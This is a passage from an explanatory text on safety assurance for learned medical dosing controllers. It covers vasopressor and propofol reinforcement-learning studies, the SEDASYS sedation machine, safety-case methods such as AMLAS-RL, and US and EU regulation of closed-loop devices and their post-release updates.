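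They counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as sudden. Clinicians usually consider a total dose above 0.5 high. The researchers compared the doctors' recorded doses with the policy's recommendations for 2,160 patients whose records they had kept out of training:

| Source of the doses | Patients with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
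| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

To produce the modified policy, they added the change from the previous dose to its inputs. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that, and λ sets its strength. Together, the two modifications cut the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5%.

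This simple repair made a large improvement, and the team found the problem before any patient received a dose. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but the modified policy's rate is still almost three times the doctors' rate. The team should have defined "close to" as a number before the test began.

The threshold also has a gap. The policy chooses among five dose levels, whose typical values are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the top level counts as sudden, but a jump from the second level does not:

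0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746

A policy could therefore satisfy the requirement by giving a tiny dose before the same dangerous increase. The published totals don't show whether the modified policy did this.

The researchers also trained simpler models to show which patient measurements influenced the policy. These models predict whether the policy recommends any vasopressor, not how much, so they can't explain a sudden change in dose. The evaluation used only past records, so it can't show whether patients would have done better under the policy.

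### What would change if the policy controlled the pump

Because the York system only recommends doses, a doctor or nurse can stop a bad one. If it controlled the pump, a sharp change in its output would reach the patient unless other software blocked it. Data from the wrong patient would also be more dangerous, because no doctor would check the dose against the patient receiving it.

The training penalty would no longer be enough, because it discourages sudden changes without preventing them. A shield could cap each change, but a low cap might delay treatment when blood pressure collapses. If the cap were 0.1 every five minutes, the pump would take about 40 minutes to go from zero to the top dose level. Clinicians would have to decide when a faster increase is justified, and the device would need a reliable blood-pressure signal to recognise those cases.

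The fallback mode would also need more thought than in an insulin pump. If the blood-pressure signal disappeared, the device might hold the last rate and call a nurse, but a faulty reading could have produced that rate, so the team would have to test the fallback from both correct and incorrect starting doses.

### Propofol control in human volunteers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) tested a reinforcement-learning policy that directly controlled the sedative propofol in 15 healthy volunteers at Stanford. The policy used the bispectral index, a score computed from the brain's electrical activity, where 100 means normal wakefulness and 0 means no detectable activity.

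Every five seconds, the policy chose one of 15 pump rates, and it received a higher reward the closer the index was to the target. It trained on a simulated 21-year-old man whose response to propofol varied between episodes. Training took 50 million episodes of 5,000 simulated seconds each, or about 7,900 years in total. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on a more varied set of 1,000 virtual patients before the human study.

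Each volunteer spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and half an hour at 60. Halfway through each period, the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. They wanted the index to stay within five points of the target at least 80% of the time.

| Target | Time within five points, published summary | Median of the 15 individual results | Lowest individual result |
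|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 67.2% | 27.7% |
| 60 | 92.8% | 89.1% | 59.7% |
| Both | 85.5% | 76.1% | 59.9% |

The paper's summary meets the 80% goal overall, but only four of the 15 volunteers met it individually, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lowest result, at a target of 40, came from a volunteer who was coughing and later admitted to having a cold.

The index also oscillated in some volunteers. In pilot studies, the researchers had blamed oscillation on noise filtering combined with the drug's delay. The training settings may have contributed. Propofol takes about 2.7 minutes to reach its peak effect, by which time the policy has made another 32 decisions. With the discount factor of 0.69 used in training, an error at the peak counts for very little:

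0.69³² ≈ 0.000007

The policy also received no record of past doses, only the distance from the target and how that distance was changing. It could therefore stack doses, like an insulin controller that doesn't account for insulin on board.

The main safeguards were the simulation tests, the frozen policy, a capped pump rate and clinicians who monitored the volunteers throughout. Moore and colleagues preferred a fixed policy partly because it made the safety case easier to present to the ethics board. But the software couldn't reliably handle a long loss of the brain signal, so the surrounding system or a person would have had to handle it.

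The study also revealed a hazard that hadn't appeared in simulation. When the target rose from 40 to 60, the policy correctly stopped the propofol, but five of eight volunteers apparently fell into natural sleep. Their index stayed low as the drug wore off, and clinicians had to rouse them. In surgery, a misleadingly low index could make a policy withhold propofol from a patient who was about to wake. Muscle activity can raise the index and make a policy give propofol that the patient doesn't need.

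Stanford Health Care's *Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Control System for Administering Patient-Specific Anesthesia*, which appears to describe the same trial, limits eligibility to people aged 18–45 and excludes smokers and anyone with a neurological disorder. The results therefore provide little evidence about elderly patients having major surgery.

In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2021) replaced the lookup table used in earlier work with a neural network, but tested it in simulation. Human testing of conventional closed-loop systems is more advanced. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* describes a study in surgical patients that combined propofol with the painkiller remifentanil.

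### SEDASYS and limits set by a regulator

SEDASYS was a machine that delivered propofol during colonoscopies and upper-gut examinations. It did not use reinforcement learning, and it automated only part of the clinician's work. The clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated the starting dose and monitored the patient. It could reduce or stop the drug automatically, but only the clinician could raise the rate.

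The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) sets out its operating limits, including these:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who were healthy or had mild disease, and were not pregnant |
| Initial maintenance rate | At most 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute |
| Increases in the rate | At least three minutes apart |
| Extra doses | At least 90 seconds apart |
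| Oxygen supply | No propofol without it |
| Early signs of low oxygen or slow breathing | Pause, then resume at a lower rate |
| Severe lack of oxygen, or no breathing | Stop until a clinician restarts delivery |

Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because the drug might not be the cause. This was a sensible restriction on automation. A more questionable choice was to let clinicians give an extra dose during an alarm for stopped breathing, with only a warning on the display.

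In a trial of 1,000 patients, researchers combined the depth and duration of low-oxygen episodes into one score. For colonoscopy, the score averaged 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the usual sedatives. However, 12 of 496 SEDASYS patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 of those given the usual sedatives. No SEDASYS patient had a serious adverse event.

An advisory panel voted eight to two in favour of approving SEDASYS in 2009, but the FDA rejected the machine the following year. When the FDA approved it in 2013, it required special training for users and an anaesthesia professional on site. The manufacturer, Ethicon Endo-Surgery, could try to have the on-site requirement removed by completing two further studies.

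In the first, with 866 patients, one confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the requirement in place. In the second, with 7,430 patients, two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would do so, or even one if poor training had caused it. If the true rescue rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no more than one would be:

(1 + 7.43) × e^(−7.43) ≈ 0.5%

Passing would therefore have been strong evidence that rescues were rarer than that. A manufacturer that wants to widen a learned policy's operating limits could likewise agree in advance which results would rule out the change.

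SEDASYS launched in October 2014 and failed commercially by March 2016, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*. In AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), the company denies that safety concerns contributed to the failure. The machine cost $150–200 per case, far less than an anaesthesia provider, but US payment rules often meant the clinic paid for the machine and not the provider. Narrow limits on which patients it could be used on reduced demand further. One hospital had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and was disappointed to lose it.

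The on-site requirement also weakened the main reason to buy SEDASYS, which was meant to make anaesthesia professionals unnecessary. AORN quotes a nurse anaesthetist who said that some clinics wanted to use the device without an anaesthesia professional on site. A safety team should treat this as a separate hazard, because users have a reason to ignore an operating limit that makes a device uneconomic.

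### What to keep and what to redo

The procedure carries over to all of these devices, although the York team used a different method for finding hazards. Most of the answers have to be worked out again:

| Question | Insulin at home | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Which phases need tests? | Overnight, meals, exercise | Starting sedation, holding it steady, changing the target, waking |
| What does the policy need to know about earlier doses? | Insulin on board | The previous vasopressor dose |
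| What could make an accurate reading misleading? | A rise caused by glucose tablets | Natural sleep during sedation |
| What might the device do first if its signal disappears? | Give the stored basal rate | Hold the vasopressor rate and call a nurse |

*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a single workflow for simulations with virtual patients, covering ventilators, anaesthesia, fluids and insulin. But each use needs its own equations and evidence for them, so the FDA's acceptance of a diabetes simulator does not support a model of propofol.

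The team also has to recalculate how quickly someone must respond. Suppose a sedated patient stops breathing, the alarm sounds after 30 seconds, and serious harm begins after three minutes. An anaesthetist who arrives one minute after the alarm has 90 seconds left to help, while one who needs four minutes arrives too late. A rule that only requires an anaesthetist on site would allow both, so an operating limit for this device should specify a maximum response time.

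## Arguing that the device is safe enough and controlling later changes

An operating limit, such as a maximum response time for an anaesthetist, protects patients only if people and devices keep to it. The manufacturer has to connect each limit, test and trial to a claim about patients, in a form that an outsider can check. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues note in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* that the FDA already suggests including a safety case in applications for infusion pumps.

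### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building the safety argument alongside the policy. It comes from the University of York, like the sepsis analysis, and adapts an earlier method for models that learn from labelled examples. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

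| Stage | What the team produces | Insulin equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | A limit on lows below 54 mg/dL |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms a developer can test | A maximum number of such lows per simulated year, for each patient |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and verification | A choice of simulator, patients and faults |
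| 4. Model learning | The policy, a log of design choices and internal test results | The frozen weights and the reward |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests close to the operating limits |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of its errors | Pump, sensor, policy and shield running together |

The third stage differs most from the original method because a reinforcement-learning developer usually has no fixed dataset. The simulator generates data as the policy acts, so the team has to set requirements for the simulator. The simulator should behave like the real system, cover the conditions of use and supply inputs in the same form as the real sensor. Training also has to revisit rare situations often enough. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

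Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle:

| | Requirement | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

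The policy passed its developers' tests, then failed to meet two of the three requirements when the verification team started it near the obstacle. An insulin policy could likewise pass tests on ordinary days and fail when every run starts with glucose at 75 mg/dL and two units of insulin still active.

A reviewer should still question the passing results. The internal test had only 1,000 trials, so with a result of 60.2%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 63%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the developers compared it with an average, which could meet the requirement even if many missions exceeded 20 steps.

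As printed, the paper's formulas for the formal check use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but require outcome 2 on at least 60% of missions. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash most of the time. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but verification software checks whatever formula an engineer gives it. Someone other than the engineer who wrote a formula should translate it back into plain language before the team relies on the proof.

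### One insulin branch, from claim to evidence

Suppose the team starts with this claim: *the policy does not cause prolonged glucose below 54 mg/dL within the operating limits.*

The team needs to define "prolonged" with a number, which in this example is 15 minutes, or three sensor readings in a row. It also needs a test for "cause", such as rerunning the hours before the low in simulation with the stored basal rate instead of the policy's doses. If the low disappears, the team counts the policy as a cause.

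The claim is also too strong. In the Vivera phase without meal announcements, 24 people spent a combined total of roughly 24 to 36 hours below 54 mg/dL over three weeks. If each low lasted half an hour, that is 48 to 72 lows in 72 person-weeks, or up to one per person per week. A safety case that allowed no such lows would fail in the first month. A more realistic claim is that the policy causes no more than one such low every two weeks in each user, not just on average, though clinicians would have to set the actual limit.

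Five supporting claims would then connect this to evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device recognises when it is outside its operating limits | Tests with faulty sensors, leaking sets and missing data | A false reading looks plausible |
| Inside them, the policy rarely proposes a dose that leads to such a low | Runs on patients and faults that the developers never saw | The tests missed a combination |
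| The shield reduces the dangerous doses that remain | A proof of the dose cap, and tests of policy and shield together | The figure for insulin on board is wrong |
| Simulated patients respond as users will | Comparison with human records that nobody used to build the simulator | Real users exercise, fall ill and eat differently |
| The device on sale behaves like the tested one | Tests on the real pump, then a trial | Someone changed a setting before release |

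The weakest claim in the safety argument is that simulated patients respond as users will. Most of the evidence in the first three rows comes from the simulator, so it can be no more reliable than this claim. Almost no evidence from humans supports the claim for a learned insulin policy.

Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in each of the other four claims and 70% confident in this one. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole branch is:

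0.99⁴ × 0.7 = 67%

More simulations might raise one of the other claims from 99% to 99.9%, which would take the total to 68%. Human data that raised the weakest claim to 80% would take the total to 77%. The percentages are judgements, but they show why another million simulated nights would add little.

Until better human data exist, the manufacturer can narrow the claim to people like those in its trials and keep the dose cap low. It also needs a separate branch of the safety argument for missing insulin.

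### The published template for artificial pancreas systems

Bagheri and colleagues published a safety-case template for these devices in 2023. It divides the controller into software that predicts glucose and software that chooses the dose. A team using the template argues in one branch that the doses are safe if the predictions are accurate, and in another that the predictions are accurate. The template also marks each point where the team has to decide whether it is describing one patient or a population. This is useful because a statement such as "one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL" may be true for one patient but not another.

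The division doesn't suit a policy that converts readings directly into a dose, because there is no separate prediction to check, but it would suit the forecasting network inside a shield.

Bagheri and colleagues filled in the prediction branch with a small neural network trained on simulated patients. Its typical error was 3 mg/dL, well inside their limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check basic physiology, such as whether the network always predicts that insulin lowers glucose. Every property failed at first, and some held only after they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. All the checks they list start from glucose readings of 109 mg/dL or higher, so they don't support any claim about low glucose.

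The training data help explain how a network could have a small average error and still get the physiology wrong. Only 0.11% of the samples were hypoglycaemic, equivalent to about a minute and a half per day. The researchers still judged that they had met their requirement to include patients with frequent lows. They had also removed ten of the 30 virtual patients because the simulator gave them negative glucose values.

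One controller requirement in the paper is reversed, so that the controller gives additional insulin while glucose is *below* target. A developer who followed it would create the overdose hazard. As with the vehicle formula, the intended meaning is easy to guess, but someone needs to check every line of a document meant to prevent dangerous doses for this kind of error.

Bagheri and colleagues left the template's deployment branch undeveloped, so the template has no argument about how the software behaves once it is running in a device. A team could use the template for its shield's forecasts and AMLAS-RL for the policy, but would have to write much of the deployment argument itself.

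### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices follow ISO 14971, the international standard for medical risk management. The manufacturer's management has to set a policy for the criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard doesn't list acceptable risks. The policy must take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. For each hazardous situation, the team then estimates the severity and likelihood of harm and compares the result with the criteria.

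If the risk is too high, the team has to look for a safer design first, then add protective measures such as a shield or an alarm, and only then rely on warnings and training. It may argue that the medical benefit outweighs a risk it can't reduce further. It also has to judge all the remaining risks together and keep checking them after release.

Teams often split the likelihood of harm into two parts. Suppose a policy creates an overdose hazard on one night in 1,000, and one in 200 of these leads to severe hypoglycaemia because the user usually wakes and eats:

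365 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 200) = 0.0018 severe events per person-year

That would be a tenth of the rate reported for two older Medtronic systems. But nobody knows the first probability for a new learned policy. Under the standard, a team that can't estimate the likelihood of harm works from the possible consequences instead.

The harder disagreement is over what to compare the device with:

| Comparison | Argument for it | Argument against it |
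|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | Patients shouldn't bear the cost of a software error | No insulin treatment meets it, so useful devices would stay off the market |
| The patient's own dosing | It shows whether switching from manual treatment helps | It sets a low bar for people who already use a good hybrid loop |
| The best existing device | It is what many patients would give up | Showing equality on rare events takes a very large trial |

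Bagheri and colleagues include versions of the first two. One of their requirements is that glucose always stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which no device achieves. They say the most significant requirement is not to increase the incidence or severity of low and high glucose.

The choice of comparison treatment can change whether the new device is judged safe enough. Suppose a group has five severe lows per 100 person-years with manual dosing, two with the new device and one with the best hybrid loop. By this measure, the new device is safer than manual dosing but less safe than the hybrid loop. The fairest comparison is with the best treatment the user could realistically have. That is the hybrid loop for someone comfortable with one, but it may be something much worse for someone who can't count carbohydrates or announce meals. In either case, the criteria should cover the worst-served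 users as well as the average.

### What the US rules ask for

US law often uses yet another comparison, a similar device already on the market, which need not be the best one. The legal basis for insulin controllers is FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). It puts into regulation a decision from December 2019 about Control-IQ. Controllers in this class can reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, provided they meet a set of binding "special controls". These include:

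- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations
- a human-factors study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely
- safe treatment when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control validated in the final design
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- a warning against use in children, except where evidence shows that it is safe

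The FDA can also require data collection after release to look for rare harms. The tracing requirement closely resembles the link between an STPA entry, its constraint and its test, so a team that has done the earlier steps already has much of the material it needs.

The regulation defines the class by what the software does, and a learned policy that calculates doses from glucose readings could fit that definition. The manufacturer would still have to convince the FDA that the policy is equivalent to a controller designed by hand. The regulation sets no maximum rate of low blood glucose and repeatedly uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so a manufacturer should discuss its numbers with the agency before starting a large trial.

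The agency's September 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is more detailed but not binding:

| Topic | What manufacturers should address |
|---|---|
| Patient hazards | Differences between patients, changes within one patient, meals, other treatments |
| Device hazards | Sensor noise, delays, lost messages, security attacks, incorrect delivery, known problems with purchased parts |
| Use hazards | Complacency, automation bias, reduced awareness, loss of skill |
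| Safety features | Fallback modes, clear conditions for starting and ending automation, delivery limits, logs, alarms |
| Computer models | Validation on independent data, the effects of uncertainty, relevance to the intended use |
| Human-factors testing | Realistic tasks and training, including how people respond to failures of automation |

Two FDA recommendations are especially relevant to a learned policy. The patient model used for design should generally differ from the one used for evaluation, so a developer who trains and tests a policy in the same simulator departs from this recommendation. Developers should also provide test results wherever the instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and intervene. For a fully closed loop, that means showing that people wake up and act at night.

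Although the guidance isn't specific to machine learning, it calls for a description of any learned model, its training, and how the data represent the intended patients. It doesn't mention rewards or exploration, which developers could document in the AMLAS-RL development log.

### European rules and dates

The Medical Device Regulation has applied in the European Union since 26 May 2021. It puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest-risk class, when a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must review these devices before sale. Some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their class, but a new learned controller can't use that extension.

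The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It would treat a learned dosing policy in a class III device as high-risk, which brings requirements for data quality, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight. The Act as adopted applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices. A manufacturer planning a launch has to check the amended text, because the 2024 timetable may no longer apply.

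Human oversight will need to be interpreted for insulin pumps, because the person overseeing the pump is asleep for about a third of the day. An alarm and a way to stop the pump provide some oversight, but the safety case must still show that they work in time to prevent harm.

### Frozen, bounded and continuous learning

How much of the safety evidence still applies after release depends on how the controller changes. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) classifies adaptations by how engineers can show that they are safe. With static assurance, the device chooses among settings that are safe in all operating conditions. With constrained assurance, a setting is safe only under certain conditions, which the device must check before using it. With dynamic assurance, the device must assess new settings while it runs, because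 nobody could approve them in advance.

| | Frozen policy | Adaptation within fixed bounds | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes during use | Nothing in the dosing rule | A few settings | Potentially every weight |
| Type of assurance | Tests of one fixed rule | Static or constrained | Dynamic |
| What the team can test before release | The exact rule that users will get | The extremes of each setting | The learning process and its safeguards |
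| Main danger | The user changes but the rule doesn't | A fault pushes a setting to its bound | The tested policy no longer exists |

Bounds help only if the team tests them in the worst permitted conditions. Take the earlier example of a leaking infusion set, which led the device to assume that one unit lowers glucose by less than the true 50 mg/dL. With a target of 110 mg/dL, the result of one full correction through a new set depends on the lowest value the device may assume:

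| Lowest value allowed | Final glucose, starting at 180 | Final glucose, starting at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg/dL per unit | 92.5 | 62.5 |
| 30 mg/dL per unit | 63 | Below zero by this arithmetic |

A bound of 30 might pass a test at 180 mg/dL but cause an emergency at 300 mg/dL. The device would need either a tighter bound or a check that prevents extreme settings when glucose is high.

Diemert and Weber also include the software that makes the changes in the STPA control structure and list its unsafe actions. For insulin, one such action would be "the updater increases the assumed insulin need while the infusion set is leaking", which a team that analyses only the dosing rule would miss.

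For most users, the best compromise is a policy that adapts within bounds. A frozen policy is easier to defend but can't follow a user's changing insulin needs. Continuously updating all the weights is hard to justify at present because each update makes the trial evidence less applicable to the policy in use.

Marketed devices already adapt, though not by reinforcement learning. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, starts from the user's body weight and then keeps adjusting its basal, correction and meal doses. Instead of counting carbohydrate, users say whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of daily insulin needs when the user changes the pod, about every three days. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, according to a description reproduced by Innolitics.

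### Changes agreed in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that marketed devices using AI were "locked", and these plans are meant to allow improvements without a new application each time. The FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

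A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between patients. For automatic updates, the 2024 text suggests defining guardrails and discussing them with the agency early. StarFish Medical, an engineering company, confirms that the 2025 version still covers continuous learning.

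A change plan for an insulin controller might allow the manufacturer to retrain a frozen policy once a year with more data from adolescents who already fall within the approved use. The protocol would specify the simulator, the test patients and the highest acceptable rate of low blood sugar. The manufacturer would generally need a new application to add pregnant users or to depart from the protocol in a way that could significantly affect safety. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a ventilator manufacturer retrains its software as planned but tests it against a different reference standard, and has to apply again.

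Small increases in risk can add up if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose an update counts as no worse if it increases time below 54 mg/dL by at most 0.1 percentage points. After five updates, a device that started at 0.3% could be at 0.8%, or nearly 12 minutes a day instead of about four, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, as the FDA does in its example of patient-monitoring software.

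Manufacturers can also make changes through ordinary applications. In December 2025 the FDA cleared Omnipod 5 to use a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, down from a minimum of 110. The performance evidence in the public summary, reposted by Innolitics (2025), is a simulated trial in which results at 100 were no worse than real-world results at 110. That comparison needs care because simulators leave out much of daily life. A reviewer would also want to compare simulated results at both targets and check that the simulated results at 110 match the real-world ones.

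### Changes that reopen the analysis

| Change | What it may invalidate | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New policy or reward | Test and trial results for the old doses | Causes of unsafe doses, then verification |
| New sensor | Assumptions about error, delay and false lows | Sensor faults and operating limits |
| New population | The range of insulin needs and what users can do | Losses, hazards and simulated patients |
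| New insulin | The curve behind insulin on board | Dose limits and forecasts |
| New role for the user | The list of who can prevent each hazard | The control structure |

Switching to a new insulin can cause the device to give too much, even if the change looks minor. Suppose the device is set for insulin that acts evenly over four hours, but the new product acts over six. Three hours after a three-unit dose, the device calculates that 0.75 units are still active, when 1.5 are. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the next correction dose could take glucose about 38 mg/dL lower than intended. The US special controls therefore require performance data for each insulin, or a clinical reason for omitting the data.

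Changes to the user's role are easier to overlook because they may be presented as display improvements. The same Omnipod 5 update changed an alert so that users can stay in automatic mode after acknowledging it. This spares them an interruption, but a safety team should ask whether users had used that interruption to check for a failed infusion set.

### Detecting drift after release

A frozen policy can drift out of its tested conditions when users, sensors or habits change. The manufacturer should watch for early signs as well as injuries:

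| Signal | What an increase may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that the shield reduces | The policy is meeting unfamiliar situations | Replay the doses and look for a pattern |
| Errors in the glucose forecasts | The user or sensor has changed | Widen the margin or use the fallback mode |
| Time in the fallback mode | Sensor data are getting worse | Compare sensor batches and phone models |
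| Extra doses or false meal entries | Users think the device gives too little | Ask them why |
| Lows below 54 mg/dL | The policy or its limits no longer fit | Pause the rollout of any recent update |

A total across all users can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 10,000 users have 7,000 lows below 54 mg/dL in a typical week. If lows occur independently, the weekly count will vary by about √7,000, or 84, by chance. Now suppose an update doubles the rate in 100 users who are unusually sensitive to insulin, from 70 lows a week to 140. The extra 70 lows are within the chance variation of the total, but they are obvious within the group of 100, where chance variation is only about eight.

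Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to choose which groups of users to monitor, by age, insulin dose, sensor model and anything else identified as important in the hazard analysis. It should also compare each user's results with their own earlier results, since the most vulnerable users may have no recorded feature in common. Sending the update to 1% of users first limits the harm but includes fewer users from small groups, so the first stage has to last long enough to include some of them.

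The 2024 guidance on change plans also raises the question of when to return devices to an earlier version. The manufacturer should rehearse the return before it is needed. As with any switch of mode, the record of insulin on board has to carry over. If the old software restores settings from six months ago, they may no longer suit the user. The return needs its own entries in the hazard analysis and its own tests.
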